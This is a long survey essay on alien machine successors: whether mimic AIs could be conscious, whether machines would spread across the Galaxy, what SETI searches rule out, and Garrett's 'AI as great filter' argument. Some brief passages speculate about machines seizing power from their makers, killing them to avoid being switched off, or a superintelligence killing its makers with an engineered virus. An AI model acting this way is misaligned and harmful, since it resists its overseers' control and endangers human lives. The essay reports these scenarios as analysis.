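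Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models are mimics because their basic training rewards them for matching human text. If that text had been different, the models would have given different answers, even if the world had stayed the same. Later training complicates this by rewarding correct answers and successful actions, but they think imitation still explains most of what the models do.

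The argument shows only that we cannot infer consciousness from behaviour that designers copied from conscious beings. Mimics could still be conscious, and a mimic might become conscious if that were the easiest way to keep up a demanding imitation.

### A machine built by aliens

Schwitzgebel and Pober expect that another civilisation's engineers would design robotic probes to explore, measure, repair themselves and deal with emergencies, not to amuse or deceive an audience by resembling something else. They therefore think we should presume that a sophisticated alien visitor is not a mimic, even if it is a machine, and so presume that it is conscious unless we have some other reason for doubt.

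Schwitzgebel and Pober do not discuss artificial successors that began as imitations of their makers, but their definition of mimicry suggests how to treat them. Suppose a species trained its first AI systems on its own writings, as humans did. Those systems would begin as mimics, with their makers as both model and audience. If one of them outlived its makers and spent a million years mining asteroids and repairing itself, imitation would no longer be the best explanation of its behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that the mimicry argument would cease to apply to AI trained mainly by dealing with the world, and it should cease to apply to this machine too. The machine's early history would still leave room for doubt about whether it was conscious, because it could have started without consciousness and become more capable without gaining it.

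A machine that began as a detailed copy of a brain would not be a mimic if its engineers copied the brain to preserve how it works. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that mimicry requires copying for an audience, so someone who follows another person's path across stepping stones to keep their feet dry is imitating but not mimicking.

A machine could also be a mimic in some respects and not in others. If a probe learned English from our broadcasts and greeted us warmly, the greeting would be poor evidence of friendly feelings, since the probe would have copied it from us for our benefit. Its ability to cross interstellar space and repair itself on the way would still count towards the presumption that it was conscious.

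We would rarely know an alien machine's history, so whether to presume it conscious depends largely on how common mimics are. Schwitzgebel and Pober expect mimics to be rare because mimicry requires special conditions. But by their account, the first machines on Earth to converse fluently were mimics. If other species developed machines in the same way, their young machine successors might often be mimics, and it would be safer to presume that old ones are conscious.

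### Silicon and living bodies

The two philosophers disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and he sees no such reason for present-day chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that unfamiliar materials can support consciousness, anyone who rules out silicon needs to give an argument. In Nautilus' *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel says that both are somewhat sceptical that future AI could be conscious, though Pober is more sceptical than he is.

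Seth offers the kind of argument Schwitzgebel asks for. He argues that only living systems can be conscious, though he allows that life need not be based on carbon. Engineers separate a computer's program from its hardware, so the same program gives the same result on different machines. Nobody has found such a division in the brain. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by passing through their membranes, and some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, and if consciousness depends on such biological processes, simulating them on a computer might likewise not make it conscious.

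According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block suggests that consciousness may require the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, not just the computations themselves.

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that a silicon chip probably could not replace a neuron in every respect that affects behaviour, and that humanlike consciousness may therefore need something very like a human brain. But they deny that every kind of consciousness must be humanlike. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, compares consciousness to flight, since hummingbirds, bats and insects all fly, but not like an eagle.

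Schwitzgebel's blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two versions of the view that consciousness depends on biology. In the first, computers can never match some general ability that consciousness requires, which is hard to maintain about a superintelligence. In the second, a machine could match every such ability and still feel nothing because it is made of the wrong material. The second may be true, but consciousness would then make no difference to what a mind can do in general terms, and Schwitzgebel thinks such a surprising claim needs its own argument.

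Seth's view may also leave more room for conscious alien machines than it first appears to. Its supporters often appeal to autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972 for the way living things continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a solar-powered robot that finds its own energy, makes spare parts from local materials, reseals its shell and builds copies of itself. He argues that it would meet the minimum conditions for autopoiesis. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

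A successor that lasted a billion years would have to repair itself, much as Schwitzgebel's robot does, because its original parts would wear out. Whether this would be enough for consciousness depends on the scale at which the repair must happen. A living cell constantly remakes its own molecules, whereas a robot might only replace a broken arm. If consciousness requires molecular renewal, a machine made of ordinary chips would not be conscious, however long it lasted. But if Scharf is right that some artificial civilisations return to biological form, the organisms they design could meet this condition.

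## Whether machine successors would spread between the stars

A machine that could shut down for ten thousand years and repair itself on waking could survive journeys that would kill any animal. Travel between stars would therefore be much easier for machine successors than for their makers, but the machines might not want to go.

### Hart, Tipler and slow probes

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He knew of nothing in physics that forbids travel between stars, and he doubted that every civilisation able to come here would lack the interest. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes moving from star to star at about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star in the Galaxy within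 2 billion years.

A simple model shows how much difference speed and stops make. Let each hop cover $d$ light-years at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, and let the probe spend $\tau$ years at each star before its copies leave. Crossing a galaxy $D$ light-years wide then takes

$$T = \frac{D}{d}\left(\frac{d}{v} + \tau\right)$$

For a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide and hops of ten light-years, the results are:

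| Speed | Stop at each star | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 500 years | 6 million years |
| 1% of light speed | 1,000 years | 20 million years |
| 1% of light speed | 10,000 years | 110 million years |
| 0.1% of light speed | 10,000 years | 200 million years |
| Voyager's speed | 10,000 years | 1.9 billion years |

To take ten billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy, the probes would have to average a million years per hop.

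The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that a civilisation could send probes to every star but pay for only a few, because self-replicating probes would build the rest. He estimated that they would fill the Galaxy in 300 million years, allowing 30,000 years for each ten-light-year hop. He added that such a probe could easily attract attention, for example by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit around an inhabited planet.

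### Sagan and Newman's objection

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. They called his approach solipsist because it implied that humanity was the only technological civilisation. They also warned that probes that replicated without limit could spread dangerously through the Galaxy, and argued that advanced civilisations might therefore avoid building them.

Self-copying probes are dangerous because their numbers could keep doubling. Starting from one 10-kilogram probe, 133 doublings would produce probes that together weigh as much as all the stars in the Galaxy. Travel times would slow the growth long before that, but the probes would stop consuming planets only if their design made them stop. A copying error could remove that part of the design, and any copy that lost it would then make more copies than the others.

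This is a good reason for a careful civilisation not to release such machines, but it doesn't protect the Galaxy from careless ones. A civilisation that feared others' replicators could wait at home and try to destroy whatever arrived, or it could station its own machines at other stars to stop them, in which case it would have spread too.

### Reasons to spread

More matter and energy would help a machine achieve almost any large goal, as the argument for instrumental convergence implies. For example, a mind that wanted as many digits of pi as possible could compute more of them with the matter and energy of each additional star.

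Copies also guard against disaster. A mind confined to one planetary system could lose everything to a single war or design fault. If it had ten separate sites, each with a 10 per cent chance of destruction in some period, the chance of losing them all would be one in 10 billion, provided the dangers were unrelated. Identical machines might share a fault, so the true risk could be much higher. But an eleventh site would add almost nothing, so protection against disaster could explain why a machine would found a handful of colonies, but not why it would fill the Galaxy.

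Selection favours machine successors that spread, even if few of them want to. Imagine that 1,000 civilisations leave machine successors. The successors of 999 stay at their home stars, while those of the other civilisation settle one star in every thousand in the galaxy, or about 100 million stars. That one civilisation's machines would then occupy more than 99.99 per cent of the inhabited systems. A traveller who arrived at an inhabited star would almost certainly meet them, and could easily but wrongly conclude that all machine minds like to expand.

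### Ivliev's quiet expansion

The economist Sergey Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that spreading becomes very attractive once a civilisation reaches "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. This requires AI that can plan over very long periods, robots that can build and repair things, the use of local ice and metal, factories for at least some critical parts, computers that last for centuries, and the ability to launch probes to nearby stars.

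Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold, and treats current plans for data centres in orbit as early steps. In June 2026, for example, SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing, ahead of a filing for up to a million of them. But as Ivliev says, such plans are company targets, and nobody has yet built a system in space that can maintain itself without supplies from Earth.

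His estimate of the cost starts with a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light, or about 3,000 kilometres a second:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

A square kilometre of perfect solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would gather this much energy in about nine hours. Humanity uses that much in a little over two seconds. At this speed the probe could cross the Galaxy in about $10^7$ years, which Ivliev puts at less than 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy's age.

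The calculation leaves out losses at launch and the difficulty of slowing down at the destination, which a probe must do to build anything there. Ten kilograms may also be far too little. The engineers who sketched a self-replicating lunar factory for NASA in 1980 assumed a starting package of about 100 tonnes. Accelerating that mass to the same speed would take 10,000 times as much energy, but humanity uses that amount in six and a half hours. The crossing time also leaves out stops, but even with a stop of 10,000 years at each star it would be only about 110 million years. Ivliev's conclusion that a civilisation with large-scale industry in space could launch such probes therefore holds even if his figures are far off, as long as someone can build a working probe.

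He imagines a programme that sends one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. He estimates that if each successful probe then made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet. The machines would mostly carry archives, scientific instruments and perhaps their makers' genomes. They would stay dormant for long periods, signal rarely, leave living worlds alone and use little of the energy around them. He therefore predicts small, inactive artefacts rather than machines that capture the light of whole galaxies.

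Ivliev's argument against people who expect civilisations to stay at home can also be used against this forecast. He says it is implausible that every civilisation would refuse to expand, because their values differ and a single exception could settle a large region. Similarly, a billion sites separated for millions of years could develop different values, and nearly all of them would have to remain frugal for the expansion to stay quiet. If one site began to use all the energy it could reach, it could outgrow the rest. Quiet expansion therefore needs something to enforce it, or a reason why growth would not be worthwhile.

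### Testing Ivliev's condition

Ivliev expresses his case for backups as an inequality:

$$pV > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability per billion years of a disaster that would destroy the civilisation if it had no backups, $V$ is the value it places on the survival of itself, its knowledge and its biological heritage, and $c$ is the fraction of its energy budget that a backup programme would use. Because $c$ is tiny, he concludes that almost any risk justifies some backups.

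The comparison has no definite meaning as it stands, because the left side is an amount of value per billion years and the right side is a fraction of an energy budget. Anyone could make the left side larger by measuring value in smaller units. The condition also assumes that backups always work and never cause harm.

All of this can be repaired by measuring everything as a share of $V$ over one fixed period. Let $q$ be the chance that disaster destroys the home system in that period, and $s$ the share of $V$ that backups would save if it did. Let $k$ be the share that the civilisation gives up by spending resources on probes, and $h$ the share it expects to lose to dangers from the probes themselves. Backups are then worthwhile when

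$$qs > k + h$$

If there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and backups would save half of what matters, the left side is 5 per cent. A civilisation that used as much energy as humanity does could launch one of Ivliev's small probes each year with about one part in 14 million of its energy, so $k$ hardly matters and the decision depends on $h$. A civilisation that saw a 6 per cent chance of its own distant copies returning to destroy everything it valued would stay at home, however little energy the probes took.

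Ivliev recognises the danger of uncontrolled copying and proposes that the machines would copy themselves only within limits, inspect one another, and obey an order to stop. But news of trouble 50,000 light-years away would take 50,000 years to reach home, and the order to stop would take just as long to arrive, so the local machines would have to enforce the rules themselves. As with final goals, backups would protect the rules from copying errors but not from a machine that decided to reinterpret them.

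Probes that cannot copy themselves avoid most of this risk. A civilisation could send one archive to each star within 100 light-years and gain nearly all the protection it wanted. The repaired condition supports this programme well, but those 10,000 stars are only one in ten million of the Galaxy's stars. Spreading to the rest requires self-replication, which raises $h$ and adds little protection. A mind would need another reason to do it, such as a goal that always benefits from more resources.

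Some minds would have no reason to send even an archive. If a machine cared only about one building on its home planet, a copy elsewhere would preserve nothing it valued, so $s$ would be zero. A civilisation could refuse all backups because it distrusted its copies or valued something that cannot be copied. Ivliev therefore goes too far in claiming that a civilisation could refuse them only if it faced no risk of disaster or placed no value on the long term.

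### Minds without natural selection

Martin Rees and Mario Livio think machines could last for billions of years without spreading. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that we imagine expansionist aliens because natural selection shaped us. Machines would develop by design, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives. Rees and Livio do expect machines to leave the surface of their planet, since machines would need neither air nor liquid water and might prefer to build in zero gravity.

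Natural selection would probably continue among machines. It needs only things that copy themselves and pass on differences that affect how many copies are made. Machines could meet these conditions, and computer viruses nearly do already. A mind spread over many stars would also struggle to keep its parts identical, because messages between them would take years or millennia and each part would have to adapt to the materials around it. Over time the parts would diverge, and those that copied themselves most would become the most common.

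This reply shows that selection would act on machines once they began to copy themselves, but not that they would begin. Selection could not act on a single mind that repaired itself and made no independent copies, so Rees and Livio are right that such a mind need not expand. They need a further argument that almost all successors would be like this.

The way machines came to power might hint at whether they would spread between the stars. If they had seized control from their makers by force, it would be a little odd for them to lose all interest in gaining more. But they might have killed their makers only because their makers could switch them off, and seen no such threat from the stars. If the makers had died out or handed over control willingly, there would be no act of aggression to suggest that the machines wanted more control.

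### Efficiency, prestige and turning inward

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, compares two models of an advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" spreads without limit and uses the resources of a huge region. A "city-state" stays in or near its own planetary system and tries to make the best use of what it has. Ćirković thinks postbiological civilisations are more likely to resemble city-states.

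Ćirković argues that a postbiological mind would lose most of the motives that made animals fill every habitat. It would have no genes to pass on, no children to protect and no competitors for food. He accuses technological optimists of inconsistency, because they explain human expansion by natural selection and then expect minds that have escaped natural selection to keep expanding. But a machine built to maximise some quantity could expand without any biological urge, because more resources would let it produce more of that quantity.

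His argument about efficiency is harder to dismiss. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a dead star or black hole could supply at least ten times as much from the same mass. A careful civilisation might therefore never need another star. The total mass-energy of the Sun would cover humanity's present energy use for about $3 \times 10^{26}$ years. Even if only a tenth were usable, it would last more than a million billion times the present age of the universe.

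Distance also makes it hard for the parts of a single mind to work together. A signal takes over four years to reach the nearest star, so a reply would arrive more than eight years after the question was sent. To a mind that thought a million times faster than we do, that would feel like more than eight million years. Ćirković reasonably concludes that expansion past a certain size makes a civilisation less efficient. But slow communication matters much less if each star has its own separate mind, and the argument doesn't rule out founding such colonies.

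He adds that colonists would damage living worlds and would lose more than they gained in wars with occupied systems, and that a civilisation with a large invasion force might turn it on its own citizens. These ethical and political concerns could restrain many civilisations, but a machine that did not care about life or freedom would ignore them.

Ćirković also appeals to human history, which he admits is his weakest evidence. He says city-states have been numerous and long-lived, while no more than two dozen imperial powers have existed. But this comparison counts states rather than territory. At its height, the British Empire alone governed about a quarter of the world's land, far more than all the city-states in history combined. Selection favours spreaders in the same way, since a few of them can end up occupying most places.

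Ćirković and Ivliev disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ćirković expects city-states to watch the Galaxy with tiny probes, as Greek cities kept scouts abroad, and Ivliev also expects small, quiet probes. They disagree mainly about whether the probes would build anything lasting where they arrived.

According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov gave a different reason in May 2026 why civilisations might not spread between the stars. He argued that complex civilisations would hand more and more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop projects driven mainly by prestige or romance. If those are the main reasons for settling the Galaxy, nobody would settle it.

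Ivliev accepts that AI might cancel flag-planting, crewed adventures and imperial monuments, but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilisation that wants to preserve its knowledge has a practical reason to send archives. Popov's argument has another weakness, because an AI that a proud species had built to bring it glory might rationally plan a galactic empire. The argument works best against expensive projects that nobody would want after calm reflection, and Ivliev's small probes are neither expensive nor obviously pointless.

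The most extreme view against expansion is the futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis, published in 2012. It holds that advanced civilisations turn inward, packing their computing into ever smaller and denser spaces until they end up in something like a black hole, outside the visible universe. In his title, Smart says that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably" do this. Dense computing shortens the distance signals must travel, but Ivliev points out that one vast computer in one place is vulnerable to a single accident. A civilisation could put nearly all its resources into dense computing and still use a tiny fraction for backups elsewhere.

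Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that civilisations that grow too fast may collapse, leaving only those that grow slowly or not at all. But even very slow growth could fill the Galaxy. A civilisation that increased its number of stars by 0.0000025 per cent a year would go from one star to 100 billion in about a billion years. The argument therefore explains an empty Galaxy only if nearly all the survivors stop growing.

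### Waiting for a colder universe

A successor might expand and then go dormant. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that old civilisations spread far enough to secure plenty of raw materials, then wait for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The reason for waiting comes from Landauer's limit, the least heat a computer can release in erasing a bit. This limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer could erase more bits with the same energy in a colder universe. Empty space is now at about 3 K. As the universe expands, it will cool towards a floor of roughly $2 \times 10^{-30}$ K, which it should reach in a little over a trillion years. The same energy would then be enough for about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures. A patient mind that wanted to compute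 as much as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to wait.

The aestivation argument assumes that a computer can get rid of its entropy only by releasing heat into the background of space. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel showed that this assumption is wrong in their *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). A computer can instead pass its entropy to the many things in today's universe that are not yet as disordered as they could be.

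For example, if the $N$ molecules in a tank of compressed gas slowly expand to twice their volume at a steady temperature $T$, they can do work equal to $NkT \ln 2$, the minimum needed to erase $N$ bits at that temperature. The temperature cancels, so the gas can power $N$ erasures whether the civilisation uses it now or in a trillion years.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel conclude that a civilisation can compute now by using up one bit of order for each bit it erases, and gains nothing by waiting. A colder background helps only after the civilisation has used up the other places where it could put its entropy. So it could compute today and still save its fuel for the cold future. This removes the main physical reason for every civilisation to wait, though some might wait for other reasons.

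The aestivation hypothesis also has trouble explaining why the stars are still shining. The Sun turns more than 4 million tonnes of matter into light every second, and it will have burned out long before a trillion years have passed. If waiting made energy $10^{30}$ times more useful, a civilisation that controlled many stars should put them out, or at least collect their light, before it went to sleep. It would also need to keep guards awake to protect its stores. Such a civilisation would already have spread, so aestivation is a reason for machines to be inactive, not to stay at home.

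### One exception is enough

These arguments give many successors good reasons to stay at home. But the Galaxy would remain unsettled only if nearly all of them stayed, because one determined spreader could settle it alone. Centauri Dreams describes this as the astronomer David Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness, which holds that alien species will not all behave in the same way.

How much force the principle has depends on how many successors there are. If each of $N$ successors independently stays at home with probability $f$, the chance that none of them spreads is $f^N$:

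| Chance that each stays home | 1 successor | 10 successors | 1,000 successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

With only a few successors in the Galaxy, ordinary reluctance might keep them all from launching probes. With a thousand, each 99 per cent likely to refuse, at least one would almost certainly launch. A civilisation may also contain many groups able to launch a probe, and all of them would have to refuse. If Ivliev's figure is right, and energy costs \$50 a megawatt-hour, the energy for one small probe would cost about \$600,000. A government might find it hard to stop everyone who could afford that.

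The argument that only one machine successor needs to spread between the stars works only if that successor is both willing to spread and good enough at it. Suppose each working probe sends out two copies, and each copy has a chance $r$ of reaching another star and working there. If $r$ is a half or less, the family of probes eventually dies out. If $r$ is 60 per cent, a family that starts with one working probe still has a 44 per cent chance of dying out, but ten separate families would all die out only about three times in 10,000. In a related model that Geoffrey Landis published in 1998, colonists can travel only a limited distance and some colonies never send out others. If too few colonies do, settlement stops and leaves large regions empty.

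The table assumes that successors decide independently, but one fact could stop them all. Perhaps no machine can survive the journey and build a working copy at the other end, or perhaps the first successor to spread prevents anyone else from doing so. If $g$ is the chance that some such common obstacle exists, the chance that nobody spreads becomes

$$g + (1-g)f^N$$

When $N$ is large and $f$ is below 1, this is close to $g$, so the varied motives of individual successors hardly matter. Only some minds would stay home to contemplate, to save resources or because they distrusted their own copies. Smart claims that every advanced civilisation turns inward, but he has not shown that physics or reason would force them all to. Aestivation would have given every mind that wanted to compute the same reason to wait, but it depended on a mistake about entropy. If there have been many machine successors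 and working probes are possible, it is hard to see what would have stopped every one of them from spreading.

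## What the silence of the sky says about machine successors

If machine successors were common and some of them spread, astronomers might expect to see galaxies glowing with waste heat, stars dimmed by collectors, or old probes near the Earth. They have looked for all of these and confirmed none. The searches are strong evidence against machines that use most of a galaxy's light, but hardly any evidence against a ten-metre probe on an asteroid, which they could easily have missed.

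A search that finds nothing still limits how common its target can be. Suppose a fraction $f$ of galaxies hosts something that a search would certainly detect. The chance of finding none among $N$ galaxies is then $(1-f)^N$, which falls to 5 per cent when $f$ is about $3/N$. After searching 3,000 galaxies and finding none that host it, astronomers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 do. The limit does not apply to anything too faint for the search to detect.

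### Waste heat from galaxies

If Hart was right that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy quickly, most galaxies should be either full or empty. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for full galaxies among about 100,000 that the infrared space telescope WISE had mapped. None turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. If one galaxy in a thousand had contained machine successors that used nearly all its starlight, the search should have found about a hundred such galaxies.

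Fifty of the galaxies gave off enough infrared light to be consistent with a figure above 50 per cent. Dust warmed by young stars or an active black hole can produce the same glow, so a search for smaller amounts of waste heat has to distinguish that heat from the glow of dust.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all the light from 19,617 galaxies at 12 or 22 micrometres as possible waste heat, which set an upper limit for each galaxy. They concluded that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies convert starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's output into heat at 300 K.

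That limit is too strict. It comes from dividing 3 by the number of galaxies whose ceiling is below the threshold, about 18,600. A galaxy that produced that much waste heat would have a ceiling above the threshold, so it could not be among the 18,600. The method cannot rule out that much waste heat in the other 1,000 or so galaxies, which make up 5 per cent of the sample. Ordinary dust probably explains the high ceilings of nearly all of them, but showing this requires a model of each galaxy.

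Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, built such models for 129 galaxies, using measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. Collectors absorb starlight and release the same amount of energy as heat, so the model has to fit the missing light and the extra heat together. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the data. In galaxies that had nearly stopped forming stars, and so contained little warm dust, they could detect collectors that intercepted only 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight.

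The light from each of the 129 real galaxies could be explained without collectors. Curtis and colleagues conclude that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have collectors intercepting a quarter of their starlight. The sample is much smaller than the other two, but the result is more reliable for machines that use only part of a galaxy.

These searches could have missed very cold machines, because Curtis and colleagues modelled only waste heat above about 100 K. They recount that Brian Lacki looked in 2016 for galaxies completely enclosed by screens only slightly warmer than empty space, and found none among roughly three million. His search did not rule out galaxies only partly enclosed by such screens.

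Machine successors might also prefer small stars, which last far longer than bright ones. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so the machines could occupy most of the stars and still intercept little of the light.

### Seven stars that looked promising

Astronomers can also search for waste heat one star at a time. A swarm or shell of collectors around a star is called a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven candidates, labelled A to G, all red dwarfs that seemed to give off too much infrared light.

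Other astronomers soon suspected that the extra light came from dusty galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds into a single spot, so it cannot separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. Sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) supported this explanation for candidate G. The radio source, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, was a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

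In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other six candidates and three newer ones, H, I and J. They compared each star's position with the centre of its infrared glow and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. They found strong signs of a background object for B and C, weaker signs for A, E, F, H and J, and no obvious sign for D and I.

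The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, bright enough to account for the extra infrared light. Since D had passed the earlier checks, the lack of any sign of a galaxy behind star I is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Suazo and colleagues underestimated how often a background galaxy would line up with a star in their original search. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1.2 in 100,000. They applied this only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the same chance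 to all 5 million stars gives about 60 coincidences. They also consider 60 unrealistic, because other checks would have rejected many of the cases, but the calculation shows that rare coincidences can produce many candidates in a large enough survey.

### Radio searches

A natural source cannot produce a signal narrower than about a millionth of its frequency, so anything much narrower must come from technology. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports about 100 million narrow signals from the directions of more than 70,000 stars, all of which came from human technology. It concludes that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a detectable transmitter pointed at us all the time.

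A transmitter at that distance would be detectable only if it were over 2,000 times as powerful as the planetary radar at the former Arecibo observatory, assuming it focused its beam equally well. It would also have to be on during the observation. If such transmitters pointed our way only 1 per cent of the time, the limit would weaken to about six stars in 1,000.

Software can also miss signals that a telescope has received. A transmitter's motion makes the frequency of its signal drift. When Margot added 10,000 artificial drifting signals to his data, his software recovered 94 per cent of them. His imitation of a widely used method that averages the data over time recovered only 25 per cent of signals with a moderate drift and 6 per cent of those with the fastest.

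The tightest limit on powerful, nearly constant transmitters comes from *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025), which modelled the roughly 6.2 million stars that happened to be in view during 1,229 Breakthrough Listen observations. It concludes that at most about one system in 100,000 within 8,000 light-years has such a transmitter, assuming its signal hardly drifts in frequency. Even if the same limit held across a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would allow up to a million such transmitters.

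Searches for narrowband signals would also miss much of the radio noise that technology now makes on Earth, because modern transmitters spread their power over many frequencies. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for this kind of emission within about 330 light-years and found 51 radio sources that seemed to coincide with stars. Fifty belonged to types of star known to emit radio waves naturally, and the other turned out not to be at the position of the star it had been matched with.

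For a typical star, Croft could have detected steady emission of about $4 \times 10^8$ watts per hertz. The Earth leaks about 400, a million times less. Garrett estimates that a Type I civilisation would leak about $4 \times 10^5$, still a thousand times too faint. But if leakage keeps growing in proportion to power use, a Type II civilisation, which uses the whole output of a star, would be millions of times brighter than Croft's limit. His search is therefore evidence against noisy Type II civilisations close to us, though it could not have detected one like ours.

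On the largest scale, *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most about one moderately large galaxy in a million emits artificial radio waves with a power comparable to that of its starlight. All these limits apply only to machines that broadcast or leak a lot of power. The searches could all miss a nearby successor that communicated by narrow laser beams.

### The unsearched Solar System

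Small probes are much harder to rule out. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) mentions two optical telescope searches near the Earth in the early 1980s, which found nothing, and one later study of photographic plates from the 1950s. It says researchers have pursued the search for artefacts less than any other part of SETI, because it often depends on expensive space missions.

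*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) suggests that we may be able to rule out probes 1 to 10 metres across on the Earth's surface, but not elsewhere, because nobody has mapped the rest of the Solar System in enough detail. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) gives a more cautious assessment even of the Earth, because the geological and archaeological records have so many gaps.

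Some promising hiding places for a probe are close to us. In *Looking for Lurkers*, Benford (2019) points to small natural bodies that share the Earth's orbit around the Sun. A probe on one of them would have raw materials, a firm anchor and a good view of the Earth. When he wrote, no SETI search or planetary radar had examined them.

Ivliev argues that the absence of artefacts is informative even if machines spread quietly, because a single old civilisation with industry in space would probably have left probes in or near the Solar System. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has established that such artefacts are absent.

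### What an empty sky can rule out

We can use Bayes's rule to work out how silence should change our opinion. We multiply the probability we gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of silence if it were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Consider three possibilities for our Galaxy and its neighbours. Machine successors may be common and loud, meaning that many use energy or broadcast on a scale we would notice. They may be common and quiet. Or they may be rare, because life is rare or because civilisations seldom produce them. Suppose we give each a third of our belief, with these rough chances of silence:

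| Machine successors are | Belief before | Chance of silence | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and loud | 33% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Common and quiet | 33% | 90% | 48% |
| Rare | 33% | 95% | 51% |

Even if machine successors are rare, a silent sky is not certain, because one might be close enough for us to notice.

The silence of the sky nearly rules out machine successors that are common and loud, but it barely helps decide whether they are rare or quiet. Those two possibilities started out equally likely, and the silence shifts the odds only to 51 to 48 in favour of "rare". It would take 43 independent pieces of evidence of the same strength to make "rare" ten times as likely as "quiet".

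The probability of loud successors depends mostly on the assumed 1 per cent chance that searches would have missed them. If that chance were 30 per cent, the probability of loud successors would be 14 per cent. The starting probabilities matter too. Sandberg and colleagues' work on the Drake equation might persuade someone to start with 80 per cent on "rare" and 10 per cent on each of the other two possibilities. They would end with 89 per cent on "rare", mainly because the loud possibility had been nearly ruled out.

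### Garrett's filter

Machine successors may be rare because AI destroys civilisations. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that a species would usually develop superintelligence before it could live on several planets. AI is mainly a computing problem, and it can speed up its own development. Settling another planet is slower because it requires a lot of energy, new materials and ways to keep bodies alive in harsh places.

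During that interval, one disaster could destroy a species, because it lives on one planet and has no separate settlements that might survive and learn from the mistake. Garrett suggests that rival states might give AI control of weapons and fall into a nuclear war faster than anyone could stop it. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a drain on resources and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. Because of these risks, he estimates that technical civilisations last only 100 to 200 years.

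He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical terms to multiply to about 0.1 and, optimistically, the terms for life, intelligence and technology to multiply to another 0.1. This gives

$$N \approx 0.01 \times L$$

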